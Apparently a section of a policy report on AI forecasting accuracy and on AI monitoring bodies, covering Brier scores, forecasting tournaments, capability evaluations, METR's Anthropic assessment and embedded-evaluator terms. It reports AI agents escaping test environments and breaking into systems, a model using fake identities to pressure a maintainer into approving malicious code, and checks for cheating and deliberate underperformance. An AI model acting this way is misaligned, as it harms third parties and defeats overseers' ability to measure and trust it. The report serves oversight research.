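If the system passes, the forecaster who said 5 per cent scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, and a colleague who said 30 per cent scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. If it fails, they score 0.0025 and 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster does slightly better than the colleague if the system fails but much worse if it passes. Over many such questions, saying 5 per cent beats saying 30 per cent only if the events happen less than 17.5 per cent of the time. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever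 happens.

The score also rewards honesty. If an event's real chance is p, a forecaster who says f can expect to score (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when f equals p, so nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. The second term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and it is largest when the event's chance is 50 per cent. This makes scores on different sets of questions hard to compare. A weather forecaster may score lower than someone predicting coups only because the weather questions were easier.

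Some tournament organisers also add the squared error for the probability that the event will not happen, which doubles the scores on yes-or-no questions without changing who wins.

### Old technology forecasts

Old forecasts rarely came with probabilities, so researchers have mostly counted how many came true. One of the largest counts was a 2012 study for the Pentagon, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them.

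*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a journal article from the same research effort, tested whether nine features of forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend in cost or performance, did better than qualitative ones. Experts had the best record at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

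Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period before or after the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, that means between 1997 and 2003. About 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer-range forecasts did.

Carie Mullins, who worked on both Pentagon studies, later applied the same rule to long-range forecasts in a study for Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examines 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, covering population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Mullins could verify 435 of them, and 35 per cent of those succeeded.

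| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 80 | 48% |
| Judging a trend without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

The table is weaker evidence against asking experts than it appears, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an early Delphi survey. Much of the numerical trends' lead came from one NASA report, in which 19 of 28 forecasts succeeded, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the other trend forecasts. The differences in the table therefore reflect a handful of documents and their subjects as much as the forecasting methods.

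Experts succeeded less often than the 21 per cent expected from random guessing, although Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing. Mullins tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and a method that is not significantly worse is not necessarily better.

In this study, the success rate barely varied with how far ahead the forecasts looked. It was 34 per cent for forecasts ten years ahead, 33 per cent for 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent for longer periods. But the scoring rule is more lenient for longer forecasts, since it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one.

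Open Philanthropy was disappointed with the Mullins study, which it had paid for. Its *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* points out that Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1978, for example, forecasters expected 55.2 per cent of Canadian women of working age to be in registered employment in 1990. The figure was 58.5 per cent, which most people would call close. Mullins counted the forecast as a failure because employment had already reached 55 per cent in 1985, just outside the permitted range. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

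Military forecasts seem to have done much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored how far each had come true, from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. A technology scored 1 if anyone in the developed world had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it in operations. A robotic scout vehicle easily met this standard, while a tilt-rotor combat aircraft scored about 0.5.

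That score is more than five times the 14 per cent that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons, but much of the difference comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti gave partial credit and did not penalise a technology for arriving early. They also dropped the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available". Both worked for the US Army Research Laboratory, and in 2025 they cited the same result to NATO as evidence that such forecasts can guide research spending (Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*). The main gap in their study, which they acknowledge, is that they did not count the important technologies the forecasters had missed.

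A more robust finding is that some kinds of technology are easier to forecast than others. In Kott and Perconti's study, predictions about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar pattern in 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967. About 80 per cent of those in computers and communication had arrived by 2000, compared with fewer than half of the whole list. Albright argues that forecasters could extend an existing trend, because computing power was already rising steadily in 1967 and its cost was falling. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but could not explain why from their data.

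All these success rates cover only selected forecasts. The Pentagon's analysts verified only about half of the forecasts they considered precise enough to check, and Mullins only 57 per cent. Kott and Perconti threw out vague predictions before they began. Open Philanthropy gives an example of a vague forecast from the 1964 RAND study, that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Nobody can say whether a chess computer met that description. Forecasts about AI often have this problem because people disagree about what intelligence is, so the published rates may be a poor guide to the accuracy of the AI forecasts that policymakers usually hear.

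Studies also differ on the direction of the errors. Both Fye and colleagues and Mullins found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late. Lin (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that forecasts of military technology in the United States tend to be optimistic, partly because programme managers who need money exaggerate what they can deliver. These findings are compatible, since the first two studies drew on many kinds of document and Lin writes about people with a stake in the technology. AI companies have a similar stake when they tell governments what their next models will do.

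### IARPA's geopolitical tournament

Counting old forecasts cannot show why some people predict better than others. IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind the FUSE scanning software, set out to test this between 2011 and 2015 by funding five university teams to forecast hundreds of political, economic and military events. A typical question, cited in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, was whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013. The teams could use any methods. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the team with the best Brier score won.

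The Good Judgment Project, led by psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, won every year. It randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to measure the effect of each. Some took a course of less than an hour on probability, common biases and how to base a first estimate on how often similar events have happened before. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported that this training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent over the control group across four years of tournaments. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that volunteers who worked in teams did about 10 per cent better than those who worked alone.

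These gains are useful but modest. A forecaster with a score of 0.20 would improve to about 0.18.

The project did more to improve its results by choosing people and combining their forecasts. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people and found that the same people tended to do well over time. Each year the project put its best performers, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. If their success had been luck, they should have slipped back towards the average the following year, but they did not in either of the two years covered by *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015). But the project did not assign people to the elite teams at random, so it is hard to separate their talent from the benefit of working with other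 good forecasters.

The researchers then averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and pushed the result towards 0 or 100 per cent. The last step makes sense if each person knows something different. If ten people with separate evidence each say 70 per cent, their combined evidence justifies more than 70 per cent. IARPA (2017) lists the advantage of averaging the most accurate forecasters' predictions among the programme's main findings.

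Using all these methods, the project beat IARPA's official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that 86.2 per cent of the project's daily forecasts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50 per cent. That figure is harder to interpret, because many questions ask whether something dramatic will happen soon, and anyone who always answers "no" will usually be right.

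The tournament gives governments little evidence about how well people can forecast a decade ahead. Most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead, and there were no ten-year questions. In an analysis reproduced by Open Philanthropy, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at picking the more likely answer about 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance at that point, and were roughly as accurate as they were 125 days before closing, which is encouraging for forecasts of about a year.

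An earlier study by Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, looked further ahead. Experts' probabilities differed from how often events happened by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead, and about 16 points for forecasts three to five years ahead. Calibration declined less than people often claim. But non-experts, who were forecasting for countries outside their speciality, were slightly better calibrated than the experts over the longer period.

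### A tournament that included AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought superforecasters and specialists together to forecast threats to humanity. The tournament ran from June to October, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, so it ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants answered up to 172 questions, some about the near future and others about the end of the century. By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of them.

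The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with events. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome for the AI questions, and each group's median forecast for the climate questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | Higher than expected |
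| AI's score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | Higher than expected |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher than expected |
| When AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
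| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. Across the four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists gave them 24.6 per cent. If the olympiad forecasts were scored as answers to a yes-or-no question, superforecasters would have a Brier score of 0.95 and specialists 0.84, where lower is better. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

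One surprising result proves little, because events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. Four surprising results in the same direction are more worrying, but they are not independent, because all four depended on how quickly language models would improve. A forecaster who got that wrong would probably get all four wrong.

On the climate questions, both groups made the opposite error and were too optimistic, the specialists more so. Specialists expected 60 times as much carbon capture as took place, while superforecasters expected 32 times as much. The specialists' advantage on AI may therefore reflect a general optimism about technology that happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate. A government that always trusted the more optimistic group would have had better forecasts of AI but worse forecasts of carbon capture.

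The difference is probably because developers can raise a test score by training a better model, while carbon capture needs expensive plants and someone to pay for them. Forecasters may make a similar mistake about AI adoption by assuming that firms will reorganise their work as quickly as models improve. The climate results are a reason to look for this error, but they do not show that anyone made it. The institute's main findings on AI concern test results and the olympiad rather than adoption.

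Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. This agrees with what Fye and colleagues found about quantitative methods.

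The institute had also hoped to learn whose views of long-term danger deserved more trust, but it found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on near-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. This finding gives no reason to trust the best short-term forecasters more than others on whether AI will threaten humanity.

### The expert panel and the forecasts of 2026

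The Forecasting Research Institute started a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in summer 2025. In its second round, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The experts included computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff at policy institutes.

In that round, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls such a solution a major achievement for mathematics.

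A forecast that gives a 60 per cent chance of success by 2040 receives the same Brier score, 0.16, whether success comes in the first year or the last. If the chance is the same every year, the forecast implies only about a 6 per cent chance in the first year, so the score would not reflect how surprising such an early success was. The score on a question with one distant deadline can therefore miss a large error about timing, so an organiser who wants to know whether officials have time to prepare should also ask about 2027, 2028 and 2030.

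Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A minister who consults a single adviser may therefore get an answer that depends heavily on the choice of adviser. Nearly all the panel's forecasts were for slower progress than AI company leaders were predicting.

In 2026 the panel began to repeat questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers the first repeated question, which panellists had answered a year earlier, and new questions about near-term progress on a test of how long a task AI can complete. Keeping the wording the same lets readers see whether experts have changed their minds, because new wording could shift the answers by itself.

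Shorter-term forecasts already have a track record. State of AI Report's *Predictions* covers the forecasts that this annual industry review makes for the following twelve months and then grades. It lists three common mistakes. Some forecasts were too early, such as a 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. The review graded it a miss a year later, but it subsequently came true. Other forecasts underestimated investors' enthusiasm, and the worst recent miss was a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would decline. Others named the right trend but the wrong company, as with AI that runs on Apple's devices.

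This record comes from writers who chose the questions and graded their own predictions. Still, it suggests that forecasts about AI do not all err in the same direction. Forecasters underestimated how well models would do on tests, but the review's writers sometimes expected business developments too soon and sometimes wrongly expected investment to fade. The evidence gives more support for correcting forecasts of test scores upwards than for correcting every AI forecast in the same direction.

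AI systems can also make forecasts, which might allow a monitor to update forecasts on thousands of questions every day. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI forecasters with professionals on the same questions and hides the professionals' answers from the AI systems. Professionals were still ahead in its spring 2026 contest (*FutureEval Spring Results*). *AI forecasting in 2026* warns against relying on studies that claim AI has caught up, because researchers often test models on past events, and a model may have picked up the answer from its training data or from a search.

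### How an AI monitor could use forecasts

Forecasts have been most accurate over periods of months, so an organization monitoring AI could ask forecasters to predict the results of its next few rounds of testing. "Will any model released before 1 July 2027 complete more than half of these hacking tasks?" can be scored, unlike "Will AI become dangerous?", because it has a deadline and a clear result. Officials can compare the forecast with the test result a few months later.

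Staff should record a numerical probability, because two forecasts that could both be called "unlikely" can call for different decisions. Suppose that preparing for an event costs £5 million, and being caught unprepared would add £100 million to the damage. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of the event is above 5 per cent. Officials would prepare if the event were as likely as the specialists thought the olympiad result was (8.6 per cent), but not if it were as likely as the superforecasters thought (below 5 per cent).

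The monitor would also need a simple rule to compare its forecasters with, such as extending the trend in the last year's scores. If the forecasters cannot beat the trend line over time, the monitor could use the line instead and spend the money it saves on testing. It should expect the line to fail as scores approach 100 per cent, though, because they cannot go higher.

Forecasts about AI need frequent updates because they go out of date quickly. Participants in the 2022 tournament gave their answers before ChatGPT was released, so a government relying on those answers in 2024 would have been using opinions that predated it. A monitor could ask the same questions every month or quarter and keep the old answers next to the new ones, so that bad forecasts stay visible.

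Short-range forecasts are less useful to lawmakers, who may need two years to pass a law. For longer-range questions, a monitor could adopt the National Research Council's use of signposts and forecast the next observable step toward a distant danger. It would still have to choose the right steps, and a good Brier score on those forecasts would not prove that it had chosen correctly.

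## AI monitoring bodies at work since 2023

Forecasts of test results are useful only if somebody runs the tests. Governments began creating institutes to run them in November 2023, when Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. A European regulator, two expert panels and several private evaluators have since joined them.

### The British and American institutes

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, building on a taskforce it had set up earlier that year with £100 million. The institute is part of the science and technology ministry and has no founding statute, so it cannot compel companies to give it access to their models. Companies have still let it test many of their models, often before release. It has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, making it far bigger than any European technology assessment office.

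The institute has published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarised two years of results from tests of more than 30 models. The latest models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. This testing is close to the continuous measurement that Whittlestone and Clark asked governments for in 2021.

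The American institute opened at about the same time inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had tested face recognition systems. Congress gave the institute $10 million for 2024. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. It later examined models from both companies jointly with the British institute.

The US AI Safety Institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025 it compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It found DeepSeek's models less capable and much easier for attackers to hijack. It also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims, because the president's AI plan of July 2025 required this. Politicians had therefore chosen part of what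 CAISI studied, as committee chairs did for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), though the hijacking tests may still be sound.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created its AI Office in January 2024 and pays for it from the EU budget. The office has more than 125 staff, though many work on research funding and industrial policy. Unlike the two institutes, it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to also assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes a model is in this second group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

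These duties began in August 2025, but the office could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and restrict the model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the office to a dangerous model.

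The Commission has made little use of these powers so far. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. If the investigations go ahead, they will start from the companies' disclosures rather than from anything the office measured.

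### The two expert panels

The countries at Bletchley also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of published research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate an advisory panel. The British institute provides the secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In between, Bengio's team published two shorter updates because a yearly report could not keep up with the field. Much like OTA's reports, the report sets out evidence without recommending policy.

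The UN General Assembly established its own scientific panel in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and write an annual summary for a meeting of governments. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Developing countries have a stronger voice in this process than in the Bletchley report, which may help the panel's legitimacy. But the United States, which opposed the appointments, has most of the leading AI companies, and the panel cannot make those companies give it data.

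### METR and the other bodies compared

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It became independent of its parent research group in December 2023. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU AI Office.

| Body | Legal basis | Money and people | Access to models | Main output |
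|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Part of a ministry, no statute | About £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | By agreement | Tests, software, trend report |
| CAISI | Part of a standards agency | $10 million from Congress in 2024 | By agreement | Tests and guidance |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision and the AI Act | EU budget; over 125 staff | Can demand it since August 2026 | Enforcement and guidance |
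| *International AI Safety Report* | Summit agreement | British secretariat; about 100 experts | None | Yearly review with updates |
| UN panel | General Assembly resolution | 40 members | None | Yearly summary |
| METR | Private non-profit | Donations; free computing from companies | By agreement | Tests and risk assessments |

These bodies are less independent of one another than they appear in the table. METR advises two of the public bodies, and the British institute houses the staff of the international report. If the bodies all reach the same conclusion about a model, they may be relying on the same few tests and testers.

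### How a capability evaluation works

Suppose testers want to know whether a model could break into a company's network. They first list the abilities an attacker would need, then build tasks that require those abilities, such as finding a password file on a simulated network. A program can check whether the model has found the file. The testers include easy and hard tasks, and often pay human specialists to attempt them to learn how long each one takes.

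They then give the model tools, such as a program for running commands, and a limit on how much computing it may use. Both affect the result a great deal. A model with poor tools or a low computing limit may fail at something it could do for a determined criminal, so testers try several set-ups and usually report the best result.

The monitoring bodies run each task several times and calculate the success rate. If a model solves 60 per cent of 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could easily lie between 46 and 74 per cent. If officials had planned to act at 70 per cent, they could not tell from this test whether the model had reached that threshold.

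METR also uses a measure that takes account of difficulty, the time horizon. It relates the model's chance of success to the time t that a skilled person needs for the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and b equal to 1, a model would complete 67 per cent of two-hour tasks and 33 per cent of eight-hour ones. METR found in March 2025 that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

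Finally, the testers read records of what the model did to check whether it had found the answer online, exploited a mistake in the scoring or deliberately done badly. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used another AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review caught many cases of cheating and made deliberate underperformance seem unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained and prepared the model. METR found the answers reassuring, but they came from the company itself.

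Testing a capable model can do harm. Anthropic disclosed that in one of the British institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute found no evidence of actual harm.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

A monitor wants to use the same test for years so that it can compare results, but a test stops working if people use it for long enough. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, was useful for about 18 months. It has 500 problems from the public records of 12 open-source software projects. For each problem, the model gets a description of a fault and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a change. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen on the changed code.

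To create the SWE-bench Verified coding benchmark, OpenAI paid 93 software developers to remove unclear or unfair problems, and its GPT-4o model solved about a third of the rest. By late 2025 the best models solved about 80 per cent. Some of that gain was real progress, but in February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

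OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. A model that fixed every bug correctly might score only about 84 per cent, while one that remembered the original fixes could score higher. The faulty tests hardly affected comparisons between models when scores were 33 per cent, but once scores reached 80 per cent, much of the remaining room for improvement depended on those tests.

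The 93 developers were looking for this kind of fault and still missed many cases, so more careful preparation would not have fully solved the problem. Keeping the problems secret would have protected the benchmark from memorisation, but it would also have made the faulty tests harder for outsiders to discover. A monitor can also keep harder problems in reserve and run the old and new tests on the same models for a while to link the two series of results. But sufficiently hard problems cost more as models improve, because measuring a time horizon of a week requires paying skilled people to spend weeks on the tasks.

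Anthropic had the same problem when it tried to judge how far AI could automate its own research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a security blog, notes that the company kept its rating of this risk at "low", but with less confidence than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Learning more required looking at how quickly the company itself was progressing.

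### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR evaluators, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

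Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use those models itself. It also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees. Outsiders normally see only release dates, which can be months later, and some models are never released.

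METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the evaluators agreed, but not all. They based part of their judgement on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The calculation compares how fast scores rose in two periods. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an earlier result from Anthropic, in which scores rose by 15.5 points a year before the model Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 points a year afterwards, or 1.86 times as fast.

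| What METR estimated | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The public data therefore provide stronger evidence for some acceleration than for a doubling.

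METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace went from 1 to 2, AI would have supplied 0.8 of the increase. Employees disagreed about AI's share. One thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said researchers now tried ideas they would once have skipped because of the day or two needed to set each one up.

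In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very weak evidence. A person who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for a training run, and may be testing worse ideas. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

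Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could still have seen a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models made a lasting change in that rate look more likely. A monitor that tested only products on the market would have noticed the change later or explained it wrongly.

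### What Anthropic removed

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say when it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material included measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

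Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since competitors would like to know which methods had worked, and spreading them might speed up the whole industry. But a company would also want to withhold such details for purely commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell which consideration decided a particular deletion.

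When the Pentagon withheld parts of OTA's 1988 report on missile defence, members of Congress could still read the classified version. METR is not backed by a legislature and, unlike OTA, has no subpoena power. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

Anthropic also cancelled the evaluators' check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safe. The check was under way, but the evaluators had not yet reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. It added that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

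### The August risk report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (14 August 2026) summarised the latest one, in which the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace.

METR read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "about two" would have been a more informative description of this than "less than two".

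The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the gap of 0.03 was tiny compared with the uncertainty, and a reader would naturally have imagined a much larger one. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but, unlike Anthropic, thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

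In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of other evidence, including its own tests.

Redaction has sometimes been lighter. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A general risk assessment probably threatens trade secrets less than measurements of how fast one company is improving.

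### The terms for embedded evaluators

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells its expertise in such work, but the argument about timing does not depend on that. In September, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's.

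Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team this access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

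The lack of a company veto over publication was new. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms, which gave them access only to the internal report and let Anthropic block publication. Anthropic did not block it and made no redactions. METR's study of acceleration lost most of its best evidence to redactions, even though its terms let METR disclose them. A subject's sensitivity may therefore affect what readers see as much as the contract does.

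OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Apollo and another non-profit, Transluce, have published fairly detailed terms.

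| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments of models and safety practices | Whether models work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
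| Redaction | Anthropic can require it but has no veto | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Delay | METR published one week after its acceleration study ended | OpenAI can ask for a delay | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

OpenAI controls the scope more tightly. Transluce, a non-profit, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the embedded staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see the limits. Transluce can test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but cannot publish the results.

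That last restriction would exclude the kind of evidence that mattered most at Anthropic, where the change in pace was visible in unreleased models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings. The committee is independent of the company's managers but is not a public authority.

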